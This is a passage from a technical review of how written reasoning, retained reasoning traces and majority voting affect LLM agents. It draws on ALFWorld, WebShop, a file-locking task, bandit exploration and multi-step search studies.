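Bhambri and colleagues conclude that neither the position nor the content of the thoughts explains ReAct's performance. The evidence is stronger on position. Putting all the thoughts first worked better than ReAct for three of the four models. The exception, Claude Opus, solved only four fewer of the 60 games with the thoughts first, a difference that could easily be chance.

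But reasoning written before the first action is still chain-of-thought, and it beat acting alone for every model except GPT-4. These results are therefore evidence against spreading the reasoning between actions, not against reasoning itself. Planning ahead suits ALFWorld because tasks of the same type follow much the same sequence and the home doesn't change on its own. Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge that moving all the reasoning to the start would not be possible in an environment that changed on its own.

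The placebo results are harder to interpret. Replacing the thoughts with generic encouragement did not hurt GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4, but both had done worse with ReAct than without thoughts, so there was no benefit for the placebo to remove. The two models that had gained from ReAct lost that gain with the placebo, so the content of the thoughts seems to have mattered for them. Claude Opus fell from 56.6% to 30%, well below its score for acting alone.

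The best evidence against ReAct comes from GPT-4, which solved 42 of 60 games by acting alone and only 16 when it also wrote thoughts, a difference far too large to be due to chance. One failed attempt in the later paper shows how thoughts can mislead an agent. The agent had to put a pencil on a shelf, but it wrote that the first shelf was empty, so it needed to find another, and then rejected the second because there was a mug on it.

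### What the worked examples contribute

When both examples came from another type of task, every model's success rate fell below 7%. Verma and colleagues argue that the models had succeeded mostly by imitating the examples rather than by reasoning.

Part of the collapse may have a simpler cause. ALFWorld accepts only commands in a fixed form, which the examples show the model. For cleaning tasks, the researchers substituted cooling examples, which give the agent no reason to use the cleaning command. In another test, they replaced 36 names in the examples with synonyms, such as "refrigerator" for "fridge", while the game kept the original names. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 1.6%, but GPT-3.5-Instruct still scored 47.6%.

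GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put away one object but the new task involved two. The second object needs the same commands as the first, so missing commands can't explain this drop. The model failed to extend a procedure it had just seen.

These tests show that the models relied heavily on closely matching examples. They don't show that thoughts add nothing once the examples are suitable, because the researchers didn't repeat the tests with agents that acted without thoughts. In the direct comparison between acting alone and ReAct with the same examples, two models did better with ReAct and two did worse.

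Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, removed the examples altogether. On 55 ALFWorld tasks, GPT-4o fell from 89% to 5% and Llama 3.1 70B from 84% to 11%. Reasoning models depended less on the examples. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 84% to 64% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 89% to 71%.

### Later comparisons

*ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) compared three approaches on the same number of ALFWorld games as Yao and colleagues used. The agent either acted without writing thoughts, wrote a thought before every action, or wrote one plan at the start and then only acted. The table gives success rates in percent.

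| Model | Acting alone | Thought before every action | One plan at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 85.1 | 85.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 | 53.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 29.1 | 30.6 |

All four models did better with reasoning, and a single plan worked at least as well as a thought before every action. This supports Verma and colleagues on where to put the reasoning in ALFWorld, but not their broader doubts about its value.

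Differences in setup can affect scores more than the written thoughts do. GPT-4o scored zero in every condition that Bhambri and colleagues tried in ALFWorld, because it added explanations to its commands and the game couldn't read them. The researchers chose not to write a more forgiving program to extract the commands, since the other models had no such help. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-4o can plan, because it mainly reflects a failure to follow the format.

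Results from WebShop are less favorable to thoughts. When Zhou and colleagues removed them, success rose by 7 points for Llama 3.1 70B, 16 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and fell by 7 for DeepSeek-R1. In ALFWorld, the same change lowered the scores of three of these models and raised only Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Each test had 55 tasks, so 7 points is only four tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, so they may still reason without thoughts in the prompt.

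*StateAct* (2024) also reports that many models did very well on WebShop by acting without written thoughts, and that adding thoughts often lowered their scores. It suggests that newer models may have learned such reasoning in training and no longer need a prompt for it, or that the thoughts may add clutter to text-heavy product pages.

Bhambri and colleagues found little difference in WebShop, but no model succeeded on more than 8% of instructions under any prompt. Thoughts could hardly have lowered scores that were already so low, and the tests can't show much about whether thoughts would help a model that is good at the task.

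### How a thought steers the next action

Kim and colleagues also looked at how thoughts affect the model's choice of action by stopping an ALFWorld game just after the agent had opened a microwave to heat an apple. Without a thought, Llama 3.1 8B favored the command to heat the apple but gave some probability to putting it down or walking away. A relevant thought made the right command more likely, and a mistaken one made wrong commands more likely.

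They measured this effect across all 134 games using entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more actions:

H = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability of action a. The average entropy was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. If the logarithms are natural, that is like going from three or four equally likely actions to little more than one.

In action-level voting, if the program samples many actions after the same thought, most of them will be the same, even when the thought is wrong. To get useful variety, it would have to sample a new thought for each vote, as self-consistency does with its reasoning traces.

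A thought can also cause a failure. Kim and colleagues found games that both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B solved when acting without writing thoughts but failed with ReAct. In one failure, an agent looking for a bar of soap wrote a thought that sent it back to a cabinet it had already searched.

Their remedy was to have the model describe its current situation in relation to the goal instead of planning the next action. This raised Llama 3.1 8B from 29.1% with ReAct to 60.5%, and GPT-4o from 85.1% to 93.3%. Stating the situation or the goal without connecting the two did worse than ReAct. The researchers were testing their own method, but the size of the smaller model's gain strongly suggests that the content of a thought matters. Mouseli and Moayedi similarly found that filler text did not reproduce the benefit of reasoning for agents that had to keep track of changing locks.

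## Files whose locks change: whether reasoning must be redone at every step

In ALFWorld, planning once at the start worked about as well as thinking before every action, but only the agent changed anything in the home. In Mouseli and Moayedi's file-sorting task, a background job also locks and unlocks files. The experiment separates two ways reasoning might help an agent, by letting it work something out just before acting or by leaving it notes for later.

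### One episode by hand

The agent works with three log files, alpha, beta and gamma, and a fourth file, report.txt. Each file is in one of two folders, /logs or /archive, and is either locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log file into /archive, never touch a locked file, and finish with report.txt locked. It can use at most eight commands. The opening message gives the status of every lock.

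After the second, fourth and sixth commands, the job flips the lock on a random file. A message names the file but doesn't give its new status. The agent can use a command to check the lock, or count the flips since the last status it knows. The current status differs from that one only if the count is odd.

In one episode, Qwen3-8B started with alpha unlocked and the other three files locked. It went to /logs and listed the contents, which were beta and gamma. The job then flipped gamma's lock, which made gamma safe to move, but the agent checked the lock before moving it. The same happened with beta. The job then flipped beta again, which made no difference because beta was already in the archive. The agent checked beta once more and stopped. It succeeded, but it could have worked out the results of all three checks.

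If both flips of beta had come before the move, the first would have unlocked the file and the second would have locked it again. An agent relying on a note written between the flips would have broken the rule.

### Reasoning now and reasoning kept

The agent either writes a reasoning trace before each command or gives the command immediately. Separately, the researchers keep either all of each earlier turn in the prompt, only the command and the short reply around it, or only the command. The observations also stay in every condition, so the agent always has the evidence it needs.

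They count how often the agent tries to move or delete a locked file:

V = attempts on locked files / all attempts on files still in /logs

The effect of generating reasoning is the difference in V between agents that reason and agents that don't, when both keep only commands in the prompt. The effect of retention is the difference in V between reasoning agents that keep only commands and those that keep everything. The table also shows the share of episodes in which the agent finished the task without touching a locked file.

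| Condition | Qwen3-8B, violations (%) | Qwen3-8B, success (%) | Qwen3.5-9B, violations (%) | Qwen3.5-9B, success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, commands kept | 22.8 | 44 | 15.2 | 35 |
| Reasoning, commands kept | 1.9 | 76 | 4.8 | 53 |
| Reasoning, commands and replies kept | 2.3 | 74 | 3.7 | 53 |
| Reasoning, everything kept | 1.4 | 76 | 3.4 | 65 |

Generating reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate by 20.9 points. Keeping the earlier reasoning traces as well lowered it by only another 0.5 points, which could be chance. For Qwen3.5-9B, generating reasoning lowered the rate by 10.4 points and keeping the traces lowered it by 1.4. But keeping them raised that model's success rate by 12.7 points, apparently because the model more often locked report.txt before the end.

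Keeping everything in the prompt, rather than only the commands, mattered more in longer episodes. With sixteen commands and seven flips, Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 28.5% without reasoning, 4.6% with reasoning when only the commands stayed in the prompt, and 1.7% when everything stayed. The difference between the last two rates was 2.8 points before rounding.

The conditions in these comparisons used different amounts of computation. An agent without reasoning wrote at most 12 tokens per turn, while Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters of reasoning when its earlier traces weren't in the prompt. When they were, it reached a similar violation rate with about 3,600 characters of new reasoning.

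Losing count of the flips explains few of the errors. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B made 112 violations on log files. In 106 of them, the latest explicit information showed that the file was locked, and the lock had not flipped since. The model without reasoning also checked locks more often than the reasoning agents did. Reasoning therefore seems to help the model apply the rule to information it already has, as well as keep track of changes.

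### When a note goes out of date

To test what happens to old notes, Mouseli and Moayedi searched saved episodes for moments when an earlier reply had correctly described a log file as unlocked and nothing had changed since. They continued each episode in two versions, one where the job had just locked that file and one where the file was still unlocked. The table shows how often the agent moved the file, out of 75 cases for each model.

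| Earlier replies | Reasoning now | Qwen3-8B, still unlocked | Qwen3-8B, just locked | Qwen3.5-9B, still unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B, just locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | No | 10 | 10 | 32 | 20 |
| Kept | No | 36 | 31 | 33 | 17 |
| Removed | Yes | 36 | 19 | 46 | 13 |
| Kept | Yes | 52 | 21 | 40 | 1 |

While the note was correct, it led Qwen3-8B to make many more useful moves, even without new reasoning. Once the file was locked, the same note raised unsafe moves from 10 to 31. The model was told in its prompt that the lock had changed, but this hardly affected what it did. Outdated notes did not increase unsafe moves by Qwen3.5-9B, which made 20 without them and 17 with them.

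Reasoning again made both models respond to the change in the lock. With the notes kept, Qwen3-8B's moves fell from 52 to 21, and Qwen3.5-9B's fell from 40 to one. Qwen3.5-9B checked the lock instead in 36 of the 75 cases.

Qwen3-8B still made 21 unsafe moves, so a new trace can also be wrong. In all 21 cases, the job had changed the same file's lock earlier in the episode, and the trace concluded that the file was unlocked. The researchers then labelled each announcement with its place in the sequence. When they reran both versions, unsafe moves fell from 26 without the labels to 13 with them.

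Mouseli and Moayedi did not test voting, but commands sampled from a prompt that contains an outdated note would probably all share the note's error, just as actions sampled after the same mistaken thought share that thought's error.

### Filler, state tables and borrowed reasoning

Reasoning might help because it adds tokens or because it puts the current lock status in writing. The researchers tested both explanations on 400 saved prompts per model, changing only the text just before the next command. The table gives violations as a percentage of attempts. These rates are not comparable with those from full episodes, because the prompts come from the third turn or later and the models used greedy decoding.

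| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 40 |
| Dots, as many as the trace has tokens | 47 | 40 |
| Reasoning from another episode | 82 | 40 |
| Accurate table of locks and locations | 32 | 16 |
| The model's own reasoning | 6 | 4 |

The dots made no clear difference, as in Wei and colleagues' arithmetic test. More surprisingly, the accurate table contained everything the model needed to know about the files, yet the model often moved one that the table listed as locked. With the table, Qwen3-8B also issued 148 move commands instead of 79 and made 18 checks instead of 155. A smaller share of its attempts broke the rule, but its total number of violations did not fall because it attempted more moves.

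Another test used pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file started out locked. The model wrote a reasoning trace for each history, and the researchers swapped the traces. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs when using its original trace, but did so in 43 of them when given the trace for the unlocked version. The history in the prompt still showed the file as locked. Qwen3.5-9B did the same in 41 of 104 pairs.

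The researchers also reversed only the words "locked" and "unlocked" in a finished trace. Only one pair showed a change in whether the agent moved the file. One edited trace from Qwen3.5-9B read "alpha.log: unlocked (don't touch)", and the agent left the file alone. The action seems to depend mainly on what the trace concludes the agent should do, which may be why an accurate table was a poor substitute.

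A reasoning trace describes the situation at the time the model wrote it. In a word problem, the trace stays accurate because the question never changes. When locks change between commands, the model has to redo the serial computation with the latest event included, or it may act on an old conclusion. Similarly, Anthropic recommends its "think" tool, which lets Claude reason between calls to other tools, for long chains of decisions in which each step builds on earlier ones and mistakes have serious consequences.

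New reasoning doesn't always improve tracking, though. In 303 pairs where the job had flipped a file's lock once, reasoning cut the number of times Qwen3.5-9B moved a locked file from 98 to 7. But when the flip had unlocked the file, the model moved it only 13 times without reasoning and 12 times with it. Reasoning made the model more cautious but no better at spotting files that were safe to move.

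Both models are small and come from the same developer, and a file system with four files is far simpler than most real work. The full history also stayed in the prompt. Earlier reasoning may be more useful when software shortens or deletes old observations to save space.

### Keeping earlier reasoning in larger agents

Some developers report much larger benefits from keeping earlier reasoning. The Chinese AI company MiniMax (2025) compared its M2 model with and without the reasoning from previous turns.

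| Test | Type of task | Earlier reasoning discarded (%) | Earlier reasoning kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 67.2 | 69.4 |
| τ²-bench | Customer service with tools | 64 | 87 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 31.4 | 44.0 |
| GAIA | General questions with tools | 67.9 | 75.7 |
| xBench | Web research | 66.0 | 72.0 |

MiniMax published these scores to persuade users to pass M2's reasoning back to it, and gave no margins of error. The company's later technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), also describes consistent gains but gives no figures. It reports especially large improvements in web research and software engineering, although software repair had gained the least in 2025.

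OpenAI reported a smaller gain for GPT-5. According to The Decoder, the model's score on part of an earlier version of the customer-service test rose from 73.9% to 78.2% when developers passed its earlier reasoning back to it. The developers also switched programming interfaces, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning.

The difference between M2 and the Qwen models may come from how each normally handles earlier reasoning. MiniMax designed M2 to carry its reasoning forward, while the standard chat format for Qwen3 removes earlier traces. Deleting those traces is therefore normal for Qwen3 but unusual for M2.

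"Earlier reasoning" can also mean different things. Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other companies, distinguishes "interleaved" reasoning, which lasts until the user's next message, from "preserved" reasoning, which remains after it. An agent may call dozens of tools between two user messages, so discarding reasoning only when the user writes again can leave the agent with much more of it than discarding it after every action, as Mouseli and Moayedi did.

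Even the milder deletion can make some models fail almost every task. In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on tool-use tasks with several user messages. Keeping the reasoning since the latest message but deleting all older reasoning cut Baichuan-M2-32B's success rate from 51.8% to 0.5%, and GLM-Z1-9B's from 19.2% to 2.7%. The success rates of five other models, including three from the Qwen3 family, changed by no more than 3.1 points, and that of a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0.9% to 4.9%. Size doesn't explain the pattern, because two other 32-billion-parameter models barely changed.

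An agent that loses its earlier reasoning may still solve a task but take many more steps. On one of these tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded both with and without its old reasoning, but it needed six tool calls with it and 410 without it. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) found a milder effect in software repair. Deleting reasoning mostly left the number of solved tasks unchanged, but deleting it immediately made runs significantly longer in seven of 14 configurations.

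Results for the same model can also disagree. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that retention improved Qwen3-8B's score by roughly 3% to 5%, while Li and colleagues found almost no difference on the same family of tool-use tasks.

Whether agents benefit from keeping their earlier reasoning also depends on the task. In *Think or Remember*, Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026) reran agents from identical points with and without that reasoning. On HotpotQA, deleting it reduced fully correct answers by 9 to 23 points for all four models. In ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, deleting it made no clear difference to the Qwen3 models' success, while gpt-oss-20b went from solving 3 of 88 tasks to solving 20. The researchers had built gpt-oss-20b's message histories in a custom format, which may have affected its result.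 In goal-directed conversations, such as persuading someone to donate, *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) found that keeping earlier reasoning lowered Qwen3.8-Flash's average on three of four measures.

To explain some of these differences, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* that old reasoning is valuable while it is the agent's only record of a plan or conclusion. In their controlled tests, keeping only the latest reasoning trace gave the same score as keeping all of them, 0.872 out of 1. Deleting just the latest trace lowered the score to 0.760, and deleting all of them lowered it to 0.675. Once the agent had saved the relevant code to a file, clearing its reasoning made no difference.

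But the same researchers also ran 80 complete tasks in coding, office work, security and web use. Deleting all earlier reasoning raised the average score on these tasks from 62.7 to 71.8 out of 100. Most of that gain came from the security tasks, while the coding score hardly changed.

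## Slot-machine problems: reasoning when information must be gained by trying

In the file-sorting task, the agent could learn with a single command whether a file was locked. Often an agent learns much less from one try. If it gets poor results from a new search tool, it can't tell whether the tool is bad or the first query was unlucky. To find out, it has to use the tool again instead of one it already knows is decent. Researchers study this kind of choice with the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit".

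### Two slot machines

The agent faces several slot machines, called arms, and plays one of them in each of T rounds. Each arm has a fixed average payoff that the agent doesn't know, and a play reveals only the payoff of the chosen arm. Playing the arm with the best record so far is exploitation. Playing a different one to learn more about it is exploration. Regret measures what the agent loses by not playing the best arm every time:

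R = Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ)), for t = 1, …, T

Here μ* is the average payoff of the best arm, and μ(aₜ) is that of the arm played in round t.

Suppose arm A pays $1 in 60% of plays and arm B pays $1 in 40%, so each play of B adds 20 cents of regret. A greedy agent tries A, then B, and from then on plays whichever has the higher average. There is a 16% chance that A loses its first play and B wins. A's average is then zero, and B's stays above zero because it includes a win, so the agent plays B in 99 of 100 rounds, with a regret of $19.80. A longer game wouldn't help, because the agent never gets new evidence about A.

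The upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, avoids this trap by giving each arm a score:

average payoff + α√(log t / N)

N is the number of times the agent has played the arm, t is the number of rounds so far, and α sets the size of the bonus. Suppose arm A lost its only play and arm B won eight of 20. With α = 1, A scores 0 + 1.74 and B scores 0.40 + 0.39, so the algorithm plays A next. An untried arm has an infinite score.

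Another standard algorithm, Thompson sampling, uses each arm's record to draw a random plausible payoff for that arm, then plays the arm with the highest draw. An arm with few plays has a wide range of plausible payoffs, so it sometimes gets the highest draw.

### One prompt that worked

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B, all models from 2023, on bandit problems. In the main version, one of five arms paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%, and each run lasted 100 rounds. The researchers varied five features of the prompt, with two options each, to make 32 prompts. The prompt described the arms as buttons or advertisements, and it either hinted at the need to explore or didn't. It gave the history as a full list of plays or as a summary of each arm's average payoff and number of plays.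 It asked the model to answer with one arm or with a probability for each, with or without writing out its reasoning first.

Because GPT-4 was expensive, the main experiment tested it on only ten of the possible setups, with ten runs each. The table shows how often the agent went the last 50 rounds without playing the best button. For all the GPT-4 rows, the temperature was zero and the prompt asked for a single button.

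| Agent | Runs that abandoned the best button (%) |
|---|---|
| Greedy algorithm | 48 |
| UCB | 2 |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 50 |
| Plain prompt with reasoning | 50 |
| Plain prompt with summary | 60 |
| Plain prompt with hint | 70 |
| Hint, summary and reasoning | 30 |
| Hint, summary and reasoning, with a reminder to reason | 0 |

GPT-4 explored satisfactorily only with the last prompt. With two other prompts, which called for probabilities, it also never abandoned the best button, but it kept playing all five buttons about equally often. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4. When the researchers extended runs with the plain prompt to 500 rounds, GPT-4 played the best button only a few times in more than 60% of them.

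Adding only reasoning to the plain prompt made no difference. The reminder may have mattered because GPT-4 didn't reliably write out its reasoning without it, although the gap is only three runs out of ten. The main experiment didn't test GPT-4 with the hint and the summary but without reasoning, so it can't show how much the reasoning contributed to the success.

The evidence for the summary is also weaker than it looks. Over 200 rounds, GPT-4 abandoned the best button in one of 40 runs with the summary and in about five of 40 with the full list, a difference that could be due to chance. The median payoff was lower with the summary, probably because exploration lowers payoffs at first and 200 rounds left little time to make up the loss.

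### Working out the right choice and making another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, looked more closely at why models fail. They tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, mostly on bandit problems with ten colored buttons and 50 rounds.

The most common problem was greediness. Chain-of-thought increased exploration, with the 2B model trying 40% of the buttons on average and the two larger models 65%, compared with about 25% for all three without it. But the models tried hardly any new buttons after the first ten rounds, even when the game was extended to 100 rounds. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models also stopped exploring early. The wording of the problem also affected exploration, and the 27B model tried almost 90% of ten buttons when numbers replaced the colors.

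Small models also tended to copy whatever they had done most often. The researchers took short histories of random plays and repeated the last play up to 100 times. The 2B model then chose the repeated button 96% of the time, even though the history showed a better one. The 27B model did so only 14% of the time, but was usually greedy instead.

To compare what a model works out with what it does, the researchers told the 27B model to follow UCB by writing down the algorithm, calculating every button's score and then choosing. They counted a calculation as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button. They counted a choice as greedy if the model picked the best-scoring button it had already tried even though an untried one scored higher.

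The model calculated correctly but chose greedily in 58% of all steps, and it calculated correctly and chose the button with the highest score in only 22%. The researchers report that 87% of the calculations were correct, although the parts of their breakdown add up to 90%. Based on the breakdown, 64% of correct calculations led to a greedy choice. Stronger instructions to follow the algorithm and to choose untried buttons first made little difference.

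In one response, for example, the model had played 11 times, always on blue or green, and calculated scores of about 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green. It correctly gave the untried buttons an infinite score and noted that they had high priority. But it then wrote that green had the highest score and chose it, leaving the others for later.

Schmied and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing, but in this example the action matched the trace's conclusion. The mistake was in drawing that conclusion from the scores. Mouseli and Moayedi's agents also relied more on a trace's conclusion about what to do than on the facts available to them.

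### Training on the model's own reasoning

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the 2B and 9B models on a pool of 512 bandits. Each model wrote a trace before each play, and the training made traces and actions more likely if they led to high payoffs. The researchers tested the models on new bandits.

After training, the share of the ten buttons that the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points, and its regret fell. When a play appeared in the history no more than ten times, the model copied it 35% of the time, down from 70%, but it still often copied plays that were repeated many times. Training also improved the model's tic-tac-toe play. Its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

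The benefit for the 9B model is less clear. The researchers write in the main text that training lowered its regret, but in an appendix they say the untrained model did better in the same comparison. They suggest that the trained model may have explored more, which can increase regret when there are only 50 rounds.

Without traces, the 2B model trained this way barely matched the untrained one that wrote out its reasoning. Doubling the limit on each response from 256 to 512 tokens brought the trained 2B model level with the trained 9B. But a model trained to imitate UCB instead did about as well with or without traces as UCB itself. Reasoning seems to help a model discover a good way to explore, but a model that has learned one from examples can follow it without writing out its reasoning.

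A much simpler change, making the agent try every button once at the start, also greatly improved results for all model sizes. This suggests that the models could choose sensibly once they had the information. Giving the 2B model an extra reward during training for trying new buttons raised the share of buttons it tried from 50% to 70%.

Lower regret after training doesn't prove that a model has learned to explore. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) compares trained models' choices with those of standard algorithms and attributes much of the improvement to more sophisticated exploitation.

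### When payoffs change

In an ordinary bandit problem, each arm's average payoff stays the same. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu et al., 2024) tested GPT-4 and other models on losses that changed from round to round. It measured regret against the best single action in hindsight, so an agent that switched actions at the right times could have negative regret. In most of the experiments, the model received the loss for every action after each round, including the actions it had not chosen, so it did not need to explore. The results therefore mainly show how well the model could use past losses to choose its next action.

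When losses followed a straight line or a wave, GPT-4's average regret per round usually shrank over time, and it sometimes beat standard algorithms. In another test, one of two actions had a loss of 10 and the other had none, and the losses swapped every round. GPT-4 detected this pattern, but a rule that picks the action with the lowest total loss so far gets almost every round wrong.

GPT-4 failed when the researchers added noise to the alternating losses. It also failed when the environment adapted to it, assigning a loss of 10 to whichever action GPT-4 favored and 0 to the other. In both cases, its average regret showed no convincing sign of shrinking.

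A summary of past losses could also hurt. In one test, the two actions alternated for a while and then one became permanently bad. GPT-4 had much higher regret when it saw only summarized losses than when it saw the full history. Averages and counts are enough in a bandit with fixed payoffs, where order doesn't matter, but they hide the pattern in a changing environment.

### Turning reasoning up and down

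More recent experiments vary the reasoning of models trained to produce it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, switched thinking on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared low and high settings in o3-mini. They described each agent's choices with a formula for the probability of playing arm k:

P(k) ∝ exp{β[Qₖ + φSₖ + ρ·1(k was the last arm played)]}

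Qₖ is the estimated payoff of arm k, and Sₖ is the uncertainty about it. A low β means the agent often explores at random. A positive φ means it deliberately seeks out uncertain arms, which the researchers call directed exploration. The last term represents a tendency to repeat the previous choice.

With two arms and fixed payoffs, more thinking increased directed exploration and reduced random exploration in both models. Every agent had low regret over the ten rounds, so there was little room for improvement. Over 300 rounds, the models with advanced reasoning came close to the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm.

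The other test had four arms whose average payoffs drifted over 300 rounds. An arm that started out poor might later become the best, so the agent had to keep checking the arms. Thinking substantially lowered regret, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 did better than the standard algorithms. But even with thinking, the models did almost no directed exploration, and human players had the lowest regret. Each model setting had only 15 runs.

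Reasoning gave less consistent results in three search problems from *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). In one, the model had to find the highest point of a hidden curve with one tall, narrow peak and seven lower ones. In another, it searched a tree in which some branches looked good at first but led nowhere. The third was a logic puzzle that revealed only how many hidden conditions each guess satisfied. The table shows average scores after 48 queries, where 1 is the best possible. The GPT-5 models in the "low" rows used minimal reasoning, and Qwen3-8B used none.

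| Model | Reasoning | Hidden peak | Tree | Logic puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Low | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | Medium | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5-nano | Low | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-nano | Medium | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5-mini | Low | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | Medium | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Simple search program | None | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

More reasoning improved three of the nine scores and lowered six. None of the models matched the search programs, which are only a few lines long. GPT-5 itself, tested only with minimal reasoning, scored between 0.63 and 0.78. The models often settled on an early result and used most of their remaining queries near it. The table covers one instance of each problem, but tests on 50 instances showed the same overall trend.

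Some models avoid these failures. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 came close to human performance at discovering new combinations of elements, and o1 did better still. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-32B roughly matched UCB when three arms had meaningless labels. Their regret was 0.15 and 0.16, compared with 0.15 for UCB, on a scale from 0 (always playing the best arm) to 1 (always playing the worst).

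This success was fragile. When the worst arm was labelled "Highest" and the best "Lowest", regret rose to 0.27 for Gemini and 0.79 for Qwen. The payoffs had no random variation, so trying each arm once would have revealed the best one. In a version about recommending clothes with the same misleading labels, OLMo-3.1-32B had a regret of 1.00, meaning it chose the worst option every time, even though it was asked to reason step by step.

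Agents can also commit too early when choosing whom to work with. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents delegated each of 50 tasks to one of two other agents. They typically settled on one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even when it was the worse of the two.

### What a vote does to exploration

A majority vote makes an agent's usual choice even more usual. The size of this effect is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an agent favors arm A but picks B 20% of the time. If a program samples five independent choices and plays the most common one, B needs at least three votes:

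10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 5.8%

If these probabilities stay the same for ten rounds, the chance that the agent never tries B rises from 11% without voting to 55% with it. With 21 votes per round, B would win about once in a thousand rounds.

If the choice is a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would cut B's share to 5.9%, almost the same effect as taking five votes. Experiments with temperature therefore give a rough idea of what voting might do. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched arms after 3% of losses under strict decoding settings, and more often under looser ones. But when one arm was clearly better, Gemini stayed on it 98% of the time under strict decoding, compared with 65% at a temperature of 2. Making choices more consistent can therefore help once the agent has found the best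 arm. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of temperature on how their non-reasoning models explored.

Voting can increase exploration if the model explores deliberately. Suppose 80% of traces choose B because it has been played only once. A majority vote over five traces would then raise the chance of trying B from 80% to 94%. The GPT-4 prompt that worked for Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a temperature of zero, so its exploration came from the model's own choices and not from random sampling. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning models do more deliberate exploration when payoffs are stable. When payoffs drifted, most of the exploration was random, and voting would remove much of it.

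Voting can suppress even deliberate exploration if the traces pick different arms to try. Suppose 40% of traces pick the best-known arm and 60% pick an untried arm, split evenly among four. A single sample explores 60% of the time, but each untried arm gets only 15% of the votes, so a vote over many samples would almost always select the best-known arm. Telling the model to try new arms in the order listed could prevent the split.

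Some good exploration is also random by design. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025), a language model carried out a form of Thompson sampling on a five-arm bandit and had lower regret than the classic algorithm over 100 rounds. It achieved this at a sampling temperature of 1.2, and its performance depended heavily on that setting. A vote over many such draws would nearly always choose the arm most likely to be best, which would remove the exploration the method needs.

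Schmied and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of voting. They sampled 16 responses per round in the ten-button bandit and plotted the regret and the share of buttons tried, but they don't discuss the result or give numbers for it in the text. They also tried drawing from the 16 responses at random instead of taking the majority choice, and they don't make clear which version they plotted. None of these studies reports how often a single sample and a vote would each result in a less favored arm being tried, given the same history.

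JafariRaviz and colleagues also used several attempts, but they kept the best result instead of the most common one. Splitting 48 queries into four separate searches of 12 raised GPT-5's score on the tree from 0.63 to 0.94. On the hidden peak, the score of GPT-5-nano with medium reasoning rose from 0.48 to 0.96. Most other scores improved too, although GPT-5's score on the logic puzzle fell slightly. A single search could have made all the same queries, but it tended to get stuck. If only one of the four searches found the tall peak, keeping the best result would preserve that finding, but a majority vote would discard it.

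## Tower of Hanoi and graph search: when voting on each step can work

One bad play does little harm in a slot-machine problem, but in many longer tasks a single wrong step ruins the whole attempt. An agent that is nearly always right at each step can therefore still fail most of the time. Voting on every step could help such an agent far more than voting helps with a single question, provided the errors are independent.

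### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it completes s steps without a mistake with probability pˢ. At 99% accuracy, it gets through 100 steps only 37% of the time. If a program takes a majority vote among five independent samples at each step, the vote goes wrong only about once in 100,000 steps, and the chance of getting through all 100 steps rises to 99.9%. On a single question, the same vote would add less than one percentage point to accuracy.

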